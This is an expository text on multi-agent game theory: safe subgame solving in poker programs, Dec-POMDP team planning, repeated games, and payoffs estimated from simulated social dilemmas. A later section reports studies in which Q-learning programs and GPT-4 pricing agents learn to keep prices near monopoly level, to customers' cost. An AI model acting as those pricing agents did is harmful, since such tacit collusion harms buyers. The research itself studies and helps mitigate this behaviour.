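The best values to use would be those player 1 would get in the subgame if player 2 played perfectly, which are 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails. The conditions are then 1 − 2q ≤ 0.5 and 2q − 1 ≤ −0.5, and only q = ¼ meets both. If the selling prices are swapped, the two values swap as well, and only q = ¾ meets both conditions.

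| Method | Fixed payoff with heads | Fixed payoff with tails | Chance of guessing heads | Player 1 can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe** | none | none | 1 | 0.75 |
| **Resolving** | 0 | 0.5 | ½ to ¾ | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| **Maxmargin** | 0 | 0.5 | ⅝ | 0.375 |
| **Reach with Maxmargin** | 0.5 | 0.5 | ½ | 0.25 |
| **Correct values** | 0.5 | −0.5 | ¼ | 0 |

Two numbers are therefore enough to connect the guessing stage to the rest of the game, one for each coin that player 1 might hold. In poker, there is one number for each hand. Unlike the continuation values in earlier sections, these numbers describe options that player 1 has already passed up.

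Solving several subgames separately can also go wrong, because each solution may use the same gift. Suppose player 1 plays on and a public coin toss then sends the players to one of two identical guessing stages, where player 2's blueprint strategy is to guess heads and tails equally often. If player 2 instead always guesses tails in one stage, playing on with heads is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, which is no better than selling. If player 2 always guesses tails in both, playing on with heads is worth 1, which is better than selling, so the gift has to be split between the stages. The gift may also be smaller than the blueprint implies, if player 2 would have played better after a sale. Brown and Sandholm therefore use a lower bound on each gift, and prove that the resulting strategy is at least as hard to exploit as one from earlier safe methods.

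The correct values are unknown in a large game, but a program can often estimate them well even when its strategy is poor. In a cut-down version of no-limit hold'em, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game. A perfect opponent could win 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand from one of the abstraction's two strategies and 21 from the other. But the abstraction still gave a close estimate of the second player's winnings under perfect play, at 35 thousandths per hand compared with a true figure of about 37.

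They then tested the methods on cut-down poker games by computing how much a perfect opponent could win from each strategy beyond what it would win from an equilibrium strategy, a measure called exploitability. These are some of the results, again in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The columns show how many groups of similar hands the abstraction used:

| Method | Large flop game, 200 groups | Large flop game, 30,000 groups | Turn game, 20,000 groups |
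|---|---|---|---|
| **Blueprint** | 283.7 | 41.4 | 345.5 |
| **Unsafe** | 65.6 | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| **Resolving** | 179.6 | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| **Maxmargin** | 134.7 | 19.5 | 234.4 |
| **Reach with Maxmargin** | 134.0 | 18.8 | 233.5 |
| **Reach with estimated values** | 49.3 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The method in the last row also allows for errors in the estimates. It no longer guarantees a result at least as good as the blueprint, but it performed best in all three columns. Unsafe solving also did surprisingly well. It improved on the blueprint in eight of the nine settings that Brown and Sandholm tested, but in the other it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. A designer who tried only a few settings could easily have missed this failure.

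The same technique handles bets that the abstraction left out. Earlier programs would treat a bet of $101 as one of $100. Brown and Sandholm's program instead solves a new subgame that includes the actual bet, each time the opponent makes a bet outside the abstraction. These methods were a key part of Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at heads-up no-limit hold'em. In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand.

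### Beliefs as part of the state

Another approach is to change what counts as a state. A public belief state consists of everything both players have seen and the probability of each private hand that each player might hold. Both players can calculate these probabilities if they know each other's policies. In no-limit hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible two-card hands, so the state includes 1,326 probabilities for each player. In the game built from these states, an action is a rule that gives the probability of each bet for every hand the player might hold.

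In Coin Toss, the public belief state after player 1 plays on is just the probability b that the coin shows heads. Player 2 guesses the likelier side, so the state is worth −|2b − 1| to player 1. At b = 60%, for example, it is worth −0.2. This is enough to find player 1's best first move. If player 1 plays on with a share x of heads and a share y of tails, its total expected payoff is

¼(y − x) − ½|x − y|.

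The first term comes from the sales and the second from the guessing stage. The total is zero when x = y and negative otherwise. Swapping the selling prices changes the first term to ¼(x − y), but x = y is still best.

So the belief state has the right value in both versions, and backward induction on beliefs works again. But player 2's right guess differs between the versions even though the belief is 50% in both, so the value of the belief state does not determine how to play there. Programs that use belief states need another way to recover the mixture.

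DeepStack, which Matej Moravčík, Martin Schmid and colleagues described in 2017, combines beliefs with the safe methods. It carries forward the probabilities of its own possible hands and, for each hand the opponent might hold, the payoff the opponent could expect. It looks only a few moves ahead, then uses a neural network trained on millions of randomly generated poker situations to estimate the value of every hand from the probabilities of both players' possible hands. Over 44,852 hands against 33 professional players, DeepStack won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand, but most of these players, unlike Libratus's opponents, were not specialists in the two-player game.

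ReBeL (2020), by Noam Brown, Anton Bakhtin, Adam Lerer and Qucheng Gong, learns the values of public belief states by playing against itself. It solves each subgame with a method such as CFR, but stops after a random number of rounds and acts on the strategies and beliefs of that round. In Coin Toss, the beliefs would swing between mostly heads and mostly tails from round to round, and player 2 would guess the likelier side each time. Picking the round at random mixes these guesses in the right proportions. ReBeL therefore does not have to carry the opponent's alternative payoffs from one stage to the next. It beat Dong Kim, one of the professionals who had lost to Libratus, by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069.

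### Teams whose members see different things

A team has no opponent to exploit a wrong mixture, but its members may still act on different information. The usual model is a partially observable stochastic game with common payoffs, also called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It differs from Boutilier's team model only in that the agents do not see the state and instead each get private observations, which may be incomplete or wrong.

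Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs*, divide such an encounter into a series of Bayesian games. A Bayesian game is a one-shot game in which each agent has some private information, called its type. It consists of

- a set of agents, each with a set of actions and a set of possible types;
- a probability P(θ) for every combination θ of types, which all the agents know;
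- a payoff for every combination of types and actions.

A strategy gives an action for each of the agent's types. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the strategies of a team of two, the team's expected payoff is

Σ P(θ) · u(θ, σ₁(θ₁), σ₂(θ₂)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of types.

Suppose a target is equally likely to be in the left or the right corridor. Each of two robots has a sensor that points to the correct corridor 80% of the time, independently of the other robot's. They get 10 if both enter the correct corridor, 0 if both enter the wrong one, and −10 if they split up. If each robot follows its own sensor, both choose correctly 64% of the time and they split up 32% of the time, for an average of 6.4 − 3.2 = 3.2. If both ignore their sensors and go left, they average 5, so being predictable helps them more here than using good private information.

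Both plans are equilibria, so a search that improves one robot's strategy at a time can get stuck at 3.2. The policies of Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues are also only locally optimal.

In a longer encounter, an agent's type is everything it has seen and done so far. At each step, all the agents build the same Bayesian game, with a probability for every combination of histories, and find a strategy for each agent. Each agent then looks up the action for its own history. Because the agents know one another's strategies, they can work out the probabilities for the next game without exchanging messages. The series carries this distribution over histories from one game to the next, and it plays much the same role as the beliefs in a public belief state.

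The payoffs must also include future rewards, which Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues estimate with approximations such as QMDP. QMDP values an action as if all uncertainty about the state would disappear after the present step. Suppose the two robots can also wait, with a discount of 0.9, but their sensors will give no further readings. QMDP values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9, as if both robots would know the correct corridor at the next step. Waiting is really worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The robots would turn down 5 to wait, then face the same numbers at the next step and wait again. QMDP overestimates what the robots will know later, whereas Boutilier's original method overestimated how well they would coordinate.

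The approximation makes the calculation feasible, but the games still grow quickly. By Poole and Mackworth's formula, an agent with two actions that gets one of two observations at each step has 2¹⁰²⁴ strategies for the Bayesian game after ten steps, even if its histories leave out its own past actions. Emery-Montemerlo (2005), in *Game-Theoretic Control for Robot Teams*, reduced the number of strategies by grouping similar histories, and let robots communicate when the expected gain justified the bandwidth. The resulting controllers ran in real time on increasingly realistic games of tag, some simulated and some with physical robots.

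Later work on teams also used common knowledge to coordinate players. According to *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021), this idea led to algorithms that find optimal joint policies in small games. The Bayesian action decoder used deep learning to extend the idea to games as large as two-player Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. But its approximations kept it from finding the best policy even in games small enough to solve by trying every possibility.

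### Planning for one robot at a time

Exact planning for such teams is NEXP-hard when the number of steps is fixed, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and it is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, argue that part of the practical difficulty is avoidable. A central planner that works everything out in advance can choose the agents' strategies one after another, whereas earlier exact methods chose them all together because the agents act at the same time.

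At each step, the planner keeps an occupancy state s, the probability of every combination of a hidden state and the agents' private histories. It then chooses a decision rule aᵢ for each agent, which gives an action for each of that agent's histories. The best value for two agents is

V(s) = max over a₁ of max over a₂ of Q(s, a₁, a₂).

This does not exclude the best pair of rules, because that pair consists of a rule for agent 1 and the best rule for agent 2 to go with it. The planner uses agent 1's rule to choose agent 2's, but agent 2 still never sees agent 1's observation or action.

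For the two robots, the planner's calculation looks like this:

| Robot 1's rule | Best rule for robot 2 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Always left** | Always left | 5 |
| **Always right** | Always right | 5 |
| **Follow the sensor** | Follow the sensor | 3.2 |
| **Do the opposite** | Do the opposite | −2.8 |

The planner chooses "always left" or "always right" for robot 1 because it evaluates each rule together with robot 2's best matching rule. The resulting values are also continuation values, except that no time passes between one choice and the next. Using them, the planner avoids the plan worth 3.2, where a search that improved one robot at a time could get stuck.

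Peralez and colleagues prove that the optimal value at every point in the sequence is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions of the occupancy state. For any one of these functions, an agent's total is a sum over its own histories, so the planner can pick the best action for each history separately. Suppose two agents each have ten histories and three actions. Each agent has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 decision rules, which makes about 3.5 billion pairs. Choosing one agent's rule for a given linear function takes only 10 × 3 = 30 numbers, one for each action at each history. The planner repeats this for each function and keeps the best result.

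In the worst case, an update that chooses all the rules at once takes doubly exponential time, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of histories. The sequential update takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions, but a problem with n agents then has n times as many steps. The whole problem remains as hard as before, because the occupancy state can be exponentially large and the planner may need very many updates.

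Peralez and colleagues compared the two kinds of planning with the same learning algorithm, oSARSA, giving each run one hour on one processor core and reporting the best of three. They used seven standard two-agent problems with 10, 20, 40 and 100 steps. In one of them, the tiger problem, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and must decide when to open a door. These are some of the scores:

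| Problem, 100 steps | Sequential planning | Simultaneous planning | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger** | 170.91 | 169.30 | −165.42 |
| **Recycling robots** | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.72 |
| **Box pushing** | 2,366.21 | 1,895.16 | 560.16 |
| **Mars rovers** | 255.18 | out of time | 124.73 |

On the two-agent problems, the sequential version did better than the simultaneous one in 13 of the 28 tests, including two in which the simultaneous version ran out of time, and tied in the other 15. Peralez and colleagues' claim that it outperforms the simultaneous version on all of these problems is therefore too strong. Independent learners did nearly as well as the sequential version on the recycling problem, where one agent's actions have little effect on the other.

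The advantage is clearer with more agents. In 22 tests with three to seven agents, the sequential version always produced a plan within the hour, while the simultaneous version did so in only five. With seven recycling robots and ten steps, the sequential version scored 185.5, compared with 91.07 for independent Q-learning.

The algorithm is certain to approach the optimum only if it runs long enough, and an hour was not always enough. With five agents in the tiger problem, it scored 3.84 for four steps, −0.16 for six and −5.43 for eight. Listening appears to lower the team's score by 2 per step, since the score was −4 on a two-step problem and fell by exactly 4 between four steps and six. The team could therefore have followed its four-step plan and then listened for the other four steps, scoring −4.16 instead of −5.43.

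## Pricing programs that meet again and again

Two shops that reset their prices every morning face the same payoff table each day. No resources or hidden information carry over, so only the agents' memories link one round to the next. A repeated game has only one state, so a policy that depends only on the state must treat every round alike. Agents with memory can also respond to earlier rounds, so the one-shot table may predict their behaviour badly even though it never changes.

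### Cooperation that depends on tomorrow

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times, and both know this. Both defect in the tenth round because no round follows it, and by backward induction they also defect in every earlier round. Each agent then gets 1 per round instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated.

The argument needs a last round that both agents can see coming. Without one, future rounds always matter to some degree, which the discount factor γ measures. An agent can then use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and defects forever afterwards. If both agents use it, each gets 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

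γ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = ½.

If γ is the chance that another round follows, a value of ½ means the game lasts two rounds on average, so the agents do not need a long future to sustain cooperation. The threat to defect forever is also credible in Selten's sense, because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

### One stage, two tables

The effect of memory shows up when the future goes into the payoffs. Multiplying every total by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as the payoff for a single round. With γ = 0.6, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, because the present round has a weight of 0.4 and all later rounds together have a weight of 0.6. The state game for agents that use grim trigger from the next round on is:

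| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.6 |
| **Defect** | 2.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now does best by matching the other's choice, so the dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria in pure strategies, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperating is better if the other agent cooperates with a probability above 50%. With γ = 0.9 instead of 0.6, a probability of 6% is enough.

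Vidal recommended one-shot games for encounters that mostly require coordination, and this table looks like a case in point. But it is correct only as long as nobody has defected. After a defection, every later round is worth 1 whatever the agents do now, and the state game is:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.6, 2.6 |
| **Defect** | 2.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Defection strictly dominates again. The rules and the immediate payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the history differs.

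Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti built a general method on this idea in 1990. They showed that one can divide the equilibria of a repeated game into one-shot games if the continuation values may depend on history. For each joint action a, let wᵢ(a) be the average payoff per round that agent i can expect afterwards. Its payoff in the present state game is

(1 − γ)uᵢ(a) + γwᵢ(a).

The agents' present actions must form an equilibrium of this table. The promised payoffs w(a) must also be the payoffs of some equilibrium of the repeated game, or the agents would have no reason to believe them. At γ = 0.6, promising (3, 3) after mutual cooperation and (1, 1) after anything else satisfies both conditions.

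The procedure for finding all the equilibrium payoffs starts with a set of payoff pairs large enough to contain them. Each round keeps only the pairs that some state game can produce with promised future payoffs from the current set, and the rounds continue until the set stops shrinking. This resembles Shapley's value iteration, with a set of payoff pairs in place of one number. It also works when the agents cannot see each other's actions but all see the same noisy signal of them, such as a market price. The promised payoffs then depend on the signal.

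Vidal's series of one-shot games can therefore model repeated encounters too. But whoever writes the tables must already know how the agents will respond to each possible outcome, and the rules of the game do not determine that.

The folk theorem describes how wide. Game theorists knew a version of it long before anyone published one, hence the name. Take any payoffs that the agents could average by moving among the cells of the table, and suppose that they give each agent more than the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it. If γ is close enough to 1, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields those averages. (With three or more agents, the theorem needs an extra condition, which most games meet.)

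In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1. Suppose the agents cooperate in three rounds out of four and agent 1 alone defects in the fourth. They average 3.5 and 2.25 per round. Agent 2 is exploited every fourth round, but sufficiently patient agents can still sustain this arrangement as an equilibrium, because agent 2 would get only 1 per round by refusing. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, conclude that having so many equilibria limits how far an agent can work out by analysis alone what to do against an unknown partner. Learning what particular programs do requires running them.

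### Two sellers and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran pairs of Q-learning programs that set prices for two competing sellers. Each unit costs a seller 1. Customers choose between two similar products or buy neither, and seller i's sales, scaled to at most 100 units, are

qᵢ = 100 · e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25)).

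The one-shot game has an equilibrium at a price of about 1.47 for both sellers. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. A table with just these two prices gives the following profits:

| | 1.92 | 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **1.92** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **1.47** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" between the sellers harms customers. If sellers can also choose other prices, the most profitable way to undercut a rival charging 1.92 is to charge about 1.66, which earns a profit of 41.2. Grim trigger can therefore sustain the monopoly price if γ is at least (41.2 − 33.7)/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.4.

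Calvano and colleagues gave the programs none of this information. Each program chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the one-shot equilibrium price to just above the monopoly price. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so it had 225 states and 3,375 Q-values to estimate. It chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods.

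The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0, for the one-shot equilibrium, to 100%, for a joint monopoly. The programs averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide grid of learning and experimentation rates. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, they averaged 85%, or a profit of about 32 per seller in the table above, far above the one-shot prediction of 22.3.

The two programs settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, mostly over two periods. In about half the sessions, each program's strategy was an exact best response to the other's along the path they followed. In the others, the strategies were close to best responses. The average loss over all sessions was 0.2% of the attainable payoff.

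Two control experiments suggest that the programs needed both memory and patience to earn well above the one-shot profit. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than that profit, and so did programs that gave little weight to future profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the threshold for grim trigger, the profit measure fell to 16%, and rounding the equilibrium price up to the next available price would alone produce about 12%. The one-shot table thus predicted profits quite well in both cases.

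### What happened after a price cut

High prices alone do not prove that the programs deter each other from undercutting, because the programs might not have learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore took programs that had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both set their own prices again.

The other program responded by cutting its own price in the next period. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the responding program's price fell to about 1.54 on average, whatever the size of the first cut. The program that had been forced to cut also kept its price low in that period, although its rival's last price had been high. This suggests that it had learned to expect retaliation. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases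 and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before prices recovered. The further cuts make sense as a punishment, but would not be expected from a system that merely drifted back to its resting point.

None of the programs learned grim trigger. During training each of them sometimes tried a random price, and with grim trigger the first such experiment would have started a permanent price war. Programs that learn together in this way need strategies that can recover after one of them tries a random price.

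Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The profit measure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Part of this fall reflects poorer learning, since four sellers make the table of Q-values more than 200 times as large. With extra experimentation, three sellers reached almost 75%. Random entry and exit by one firm weakened the effect more, bringing the measure below 60% and making price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

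### Objections to the pricing experiment

In the middle of the grid, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train their programs in simulation, where a session takes a few seconds.

Their own test shows that training in advance helps, but a firm cannot simply buy a program that can already collude with an unfamiliar partner. When they paired trained programs with new partners that had also finished training, the profit measure dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had its own way of coordinating. It then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

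How slowly a program learns also depends partly on its method. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared eight learning programs, each playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Five still earned about as much as random players well after the first 100 rounds. Two quickly learned to defect. Only one, S++, reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. It chooses among ready-made strategies instead of building one from single actions, so its designer had already supplied much of what it would otherwise have had to learn.

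Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, review further doubts about Q-learning. Competitors may be able to exploit such programs, and details of their design can matter a lot. For instance, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices changed substantially when the programs had the information that customers buy less at higher prices. Calvano and colleagues answer that a fully trained program is hard to exploit, but they leave open whether a rival could exploit it during training.

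High prices can also arise without any threat. In a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners that chose how much to produce kept output low and prices high. The effect was stronger when the programs had no memory and no concern for the future, so they could not have been deterring each other. Calvano and colleagues regard such results as a failure to learn and reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Their experiments with forced price cuts are good evidence that their own programs meet this stricter definition.

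But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025), proves that high prices need neither threats nor poor learning. Suppose one seller uses any algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero, as it does in the method that solved limit poker, and the other sets its prices to maximise profit against that algorithm. Prices then end up near the monopoly level. This happens even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the first, so a regulator that tested only for retaliation would miss it.

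### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues tested whether programs that need no training of this kind would also reach high prices by putting language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In the main experiment, each seller was a separate copy of GPT-4, and each run lasted 300 periods. A seller was given both prices, its own sales and its own profit for the last 100 periods. It also wrote plans and insights, which went into its instructions for the next period. It was not told the demand formula, or that its competitor was a program.

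All the sellers were told to maximise long-run profit, and none were told to collude. The researchers kept the payoff table the same and compared two versions of the instructions that differed by a few words. One repeated that the seller should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Over 21 runs with each version, both led to prices above the one-shot equilibrium. The first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to those of a monopoly. The sellers given the first version could also state, when asked, that lower prices attract customers.

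In a later version of the study, the results also hold for GPT-5.2, for unequal sellers, for sellers that use different algorithms and for first-price auctions. Three hundred periods is far fewer than 850,000, which largely answers the objection about learning time, though it is still a long time for a shop that changes its prices once a day.

The evidence about how the models kept prices high is less clear. The researchers estimated how a seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period:

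| Instructions | Effect of own last price | Effect of competitor's last price |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect profitability** | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| **Lower prices sell more** | 0.280 | 0.022 |

With the first version, a seller followed a competitor's 10-cent cut with a cut of about 1 cent. Because prices were sticky, the reaction faded over several periods and added up to about 2 cents. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the punishment is very mild. If a seller's reaction adds up to a fifth of the cut, the demand formula implies that it deters small cuts only at prices below about 1.56, well short of the monopoly price.

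The sellers may have priced to avoid worse retaliation than they would have met. Of 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to early periods of the runs, deleted a seller's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Deleting the notes cannot explain changes in opposite directions, so the written plans did influence the prices. But these effects are small compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92 and leave much of the high prices unexplained.

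Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues define it broadly, as learning algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without being designed to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the same definition. Under the stricter definition, the case for collusion is stronger for the Q-learning programs than for the language models.

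### Forgiveness and planning

Akata and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 did not take turns with a partner, also had it play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 0. One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round.

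This looks like grim trigger, but the experiment cannot distinguish it from plain exploitation. The opponent never retaliated, so GPT-4 could earn 90 in the last nine rounds by defecting and only 72 by cooperating. When the researchers told it in advance how the opponent would play, it defected from the start. The models also knew how many rounds there would be, so backward induction leads to defection throughout. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the researchers added to the instructions that the other player might make mistakes.

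Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks what kind of reasoning would lead language models to an equilibrium of a repeated game. Kang's agent assigns probabilities to the strategies its opponent might be using and updates them after every round. It then picks one of these strategies at random, according to their probabilities, and plays a best response to it, taking all future payoffs into account.

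Kang proves that if all the agents do this, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof assumes that each agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes its opponent's actual strategy, and that over time the evidence rules out every alternative that would call for a different response. The theorem also excludes some games of conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors. Under similar conditions, agents that predict only the next move and respond to it reach an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

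The theorem does not identify which equilibrium the planning agents will reach, and by the folk theorem there may be a great many. Kang's experiments avoid this problem by specifying one. Two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played each other for at least 200 rounds. After round 200, each further round followed with probability 0.75. The instructions described a cooperative strategy, including its punishments, and told each agent to expect the other to follow it.

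Three versions of the agent received this information. The first chose its action directly, with the model's usual reasoning switched off. The second predicted the opponent's next move before choosing. The third inferred the opponent's strategy and compared complete plans by simulating them. The numbers below measure how often play followed the cooperative path in rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 runs. In the promotion game, two sellers do best by taking turns offering a discount.

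| Game | Direct choice | Predict the next move | Infer and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs known** | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, payoffs learned** | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| **Promotion game, payoffs known** | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Promotion game, payoffs learned** | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |

The gap between the last two columns fits the theory, since cooperation in these games benefits only agents that take later rounds into account. But the instructions had given the planning agents the cooperative arrangement, so they did not discover it. The program around the model also contributed by running the simulations and picking the best plan. A looser measure accepted one-shot equilibrium actions as well as cooperative ones. All three versions scored 100% on it in both games when the payoffs were known, so it did not distinguish them.

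### When the agents take turns

All these experiments have the agents choose at the same moment in each round. In a pure coordination game, that detail can decide whether a bad habit survives. Suppose two agents want to use the same standard, and both prefer A:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two agents choose simultaneously in every round, both can keep choosing B forever in equilibrium. An agent that tries A alone gets 0 instead of 1 in that round, and it gains nothing later if the other keeps choosing B regardless.

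Roger Lagunoff and Akihiko Matsui showed in 1997 that this can change if the agents alternate. Agent 1 may revise its choice only in odd rounds and agent 2 only in even rounds, and each choice stands until its owner's next turn. Consider an agent whose turn comes while the other is committed to A. Let w be the lowest discounted total that it could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. If it chooses A, both agents get 2 now, and in the next round the other agent is in the same position, facing a commitment to A. That agent can then expect at least w, and because the agents always receive the same payoffs, so can the first. Therefore

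w ≥ 2 + γw, or w ≥ 2/(1 − γ).

This is the highest total possible in the game, so once either agent has chosen A, both will use A forever.

Now suppose the other agent is committed to B. Switching to A gives 0 for one round and 2 in every later round, totaling 2γ/(1 − γ). Staying with B forever gives 1/(1 − γ). Switching is better if γ is above ½. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 18 and 10. Waiting one round for the other agent to switch first gives 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, which is also less than 18. The bad equilibrium has disappeared, although the payoffs are the same. Lagunoff and Matsui extended the result to any finite number of sufficiently patient agents with identical payoffs.

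The proof depends on those identical payoffs because they make a guarantee for one agent a guarantee for the other. In a prisoner's dilemma with alternating moves, Prajit Dutta's 1995 folk theorem again allows many outcomes.

Sellers who take turns setting prices are in between, since they all want high prices but compete over who sells more. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole studied such sellers in 1988, and most simulations of pricing programs before 2020 followed their model. Calvano and colleagues instead had sellers set prices simultaneously, because software can change a price almost at once. They also warned that holding prices fixed for a while may make it easier for sellers to coordinate. If so, a rule that slowed price changes to protect customers could harm them.

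## Payoff tables estimated from long play

Calvano and colleagues could calculate the payoffs of their pricing game from a formula. In many encounters nobody can do this, because the payoffs depend on hundreds of moves by programs that learned their behaviour. Researchers can still run such an encounter many times and put the average payoffs into a table whose rows and columns are whole policies. This turns the long encounter into a one-shot game in which each player chooses a policy, but the table contains only the few policies that somebody has tried.

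In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) estimated payoff tables from long play of two simulated games, Gathering and Wolfpack. They used the tables to argue that such tables leave out much of what matters in these games.

### Apples and prey

In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. An apple grows back a fixed number of steps after a player takes it. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the other player is out.

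In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within that radius. A wolf can therefore hunt alone or try to arrive together with its partner.

Both games last 1,000 steps. Each player has eight actions and sees only a part of the grid 16 squares deep and 21 wide. The agents were independent Q-learners that used a small neural network instead of a table of Q-values, because there are too many possible views to list. They acted at random at first, and later did so in one step out of ten.

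Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a player stayed out after two hits. After 40 million steps of training, agents that had learned with scarce apples and long removals fired often, and more than those that had learned with plentiful apples and short removals.

A rough calculation shows why firing helps a player more when apples are scarce. Suppose a player can pick at most 20 apples in 100 steps. If 40 grow back in that time, each player picks 20 whether or not the other is there, so firing gains nothing. If only 20 grow back, each player picks 10, but a player on its own picks all 20. Removing the other player for 50 steps gains a player 5 extra apples, and removing it for 100 steps gains 10.

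In Wolfpack, a wider radius and a larger bonus for joint captures led to more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. Either they met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other.

### Sorting the policies and filling the cells

Neither game has an action called "cooperate", so Leibo and colleagues had to classify whole policies. For Gathering they measured how often a player fired while both players were in the game, and for Wolfpack the average number of wolves present at a capture. Their definition uses two thresholds. In Gathering, a policy counts as cooperative if its firing rate is below the lower threshold, as defecting if it is above the upper one, and as neither if it is in between.

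The cooperators for Gathering were policies trained with plentiful apples and short removal times, and the defectors were policies trained with scarce apples and long removal times. The researchers drew policies from these groups, let them play an episode, and added the rewards to the matching cell of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled, and made a separate table for each combination of apple regrowth and removal times.

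Each table has four average payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues count it as a social dilemma if R exceeds P, S and the average of T and S, and if there is also a reason to defect. That reason can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Three well-known games meet these conditions:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
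|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed |
| **Stag hunt** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fear |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Both |

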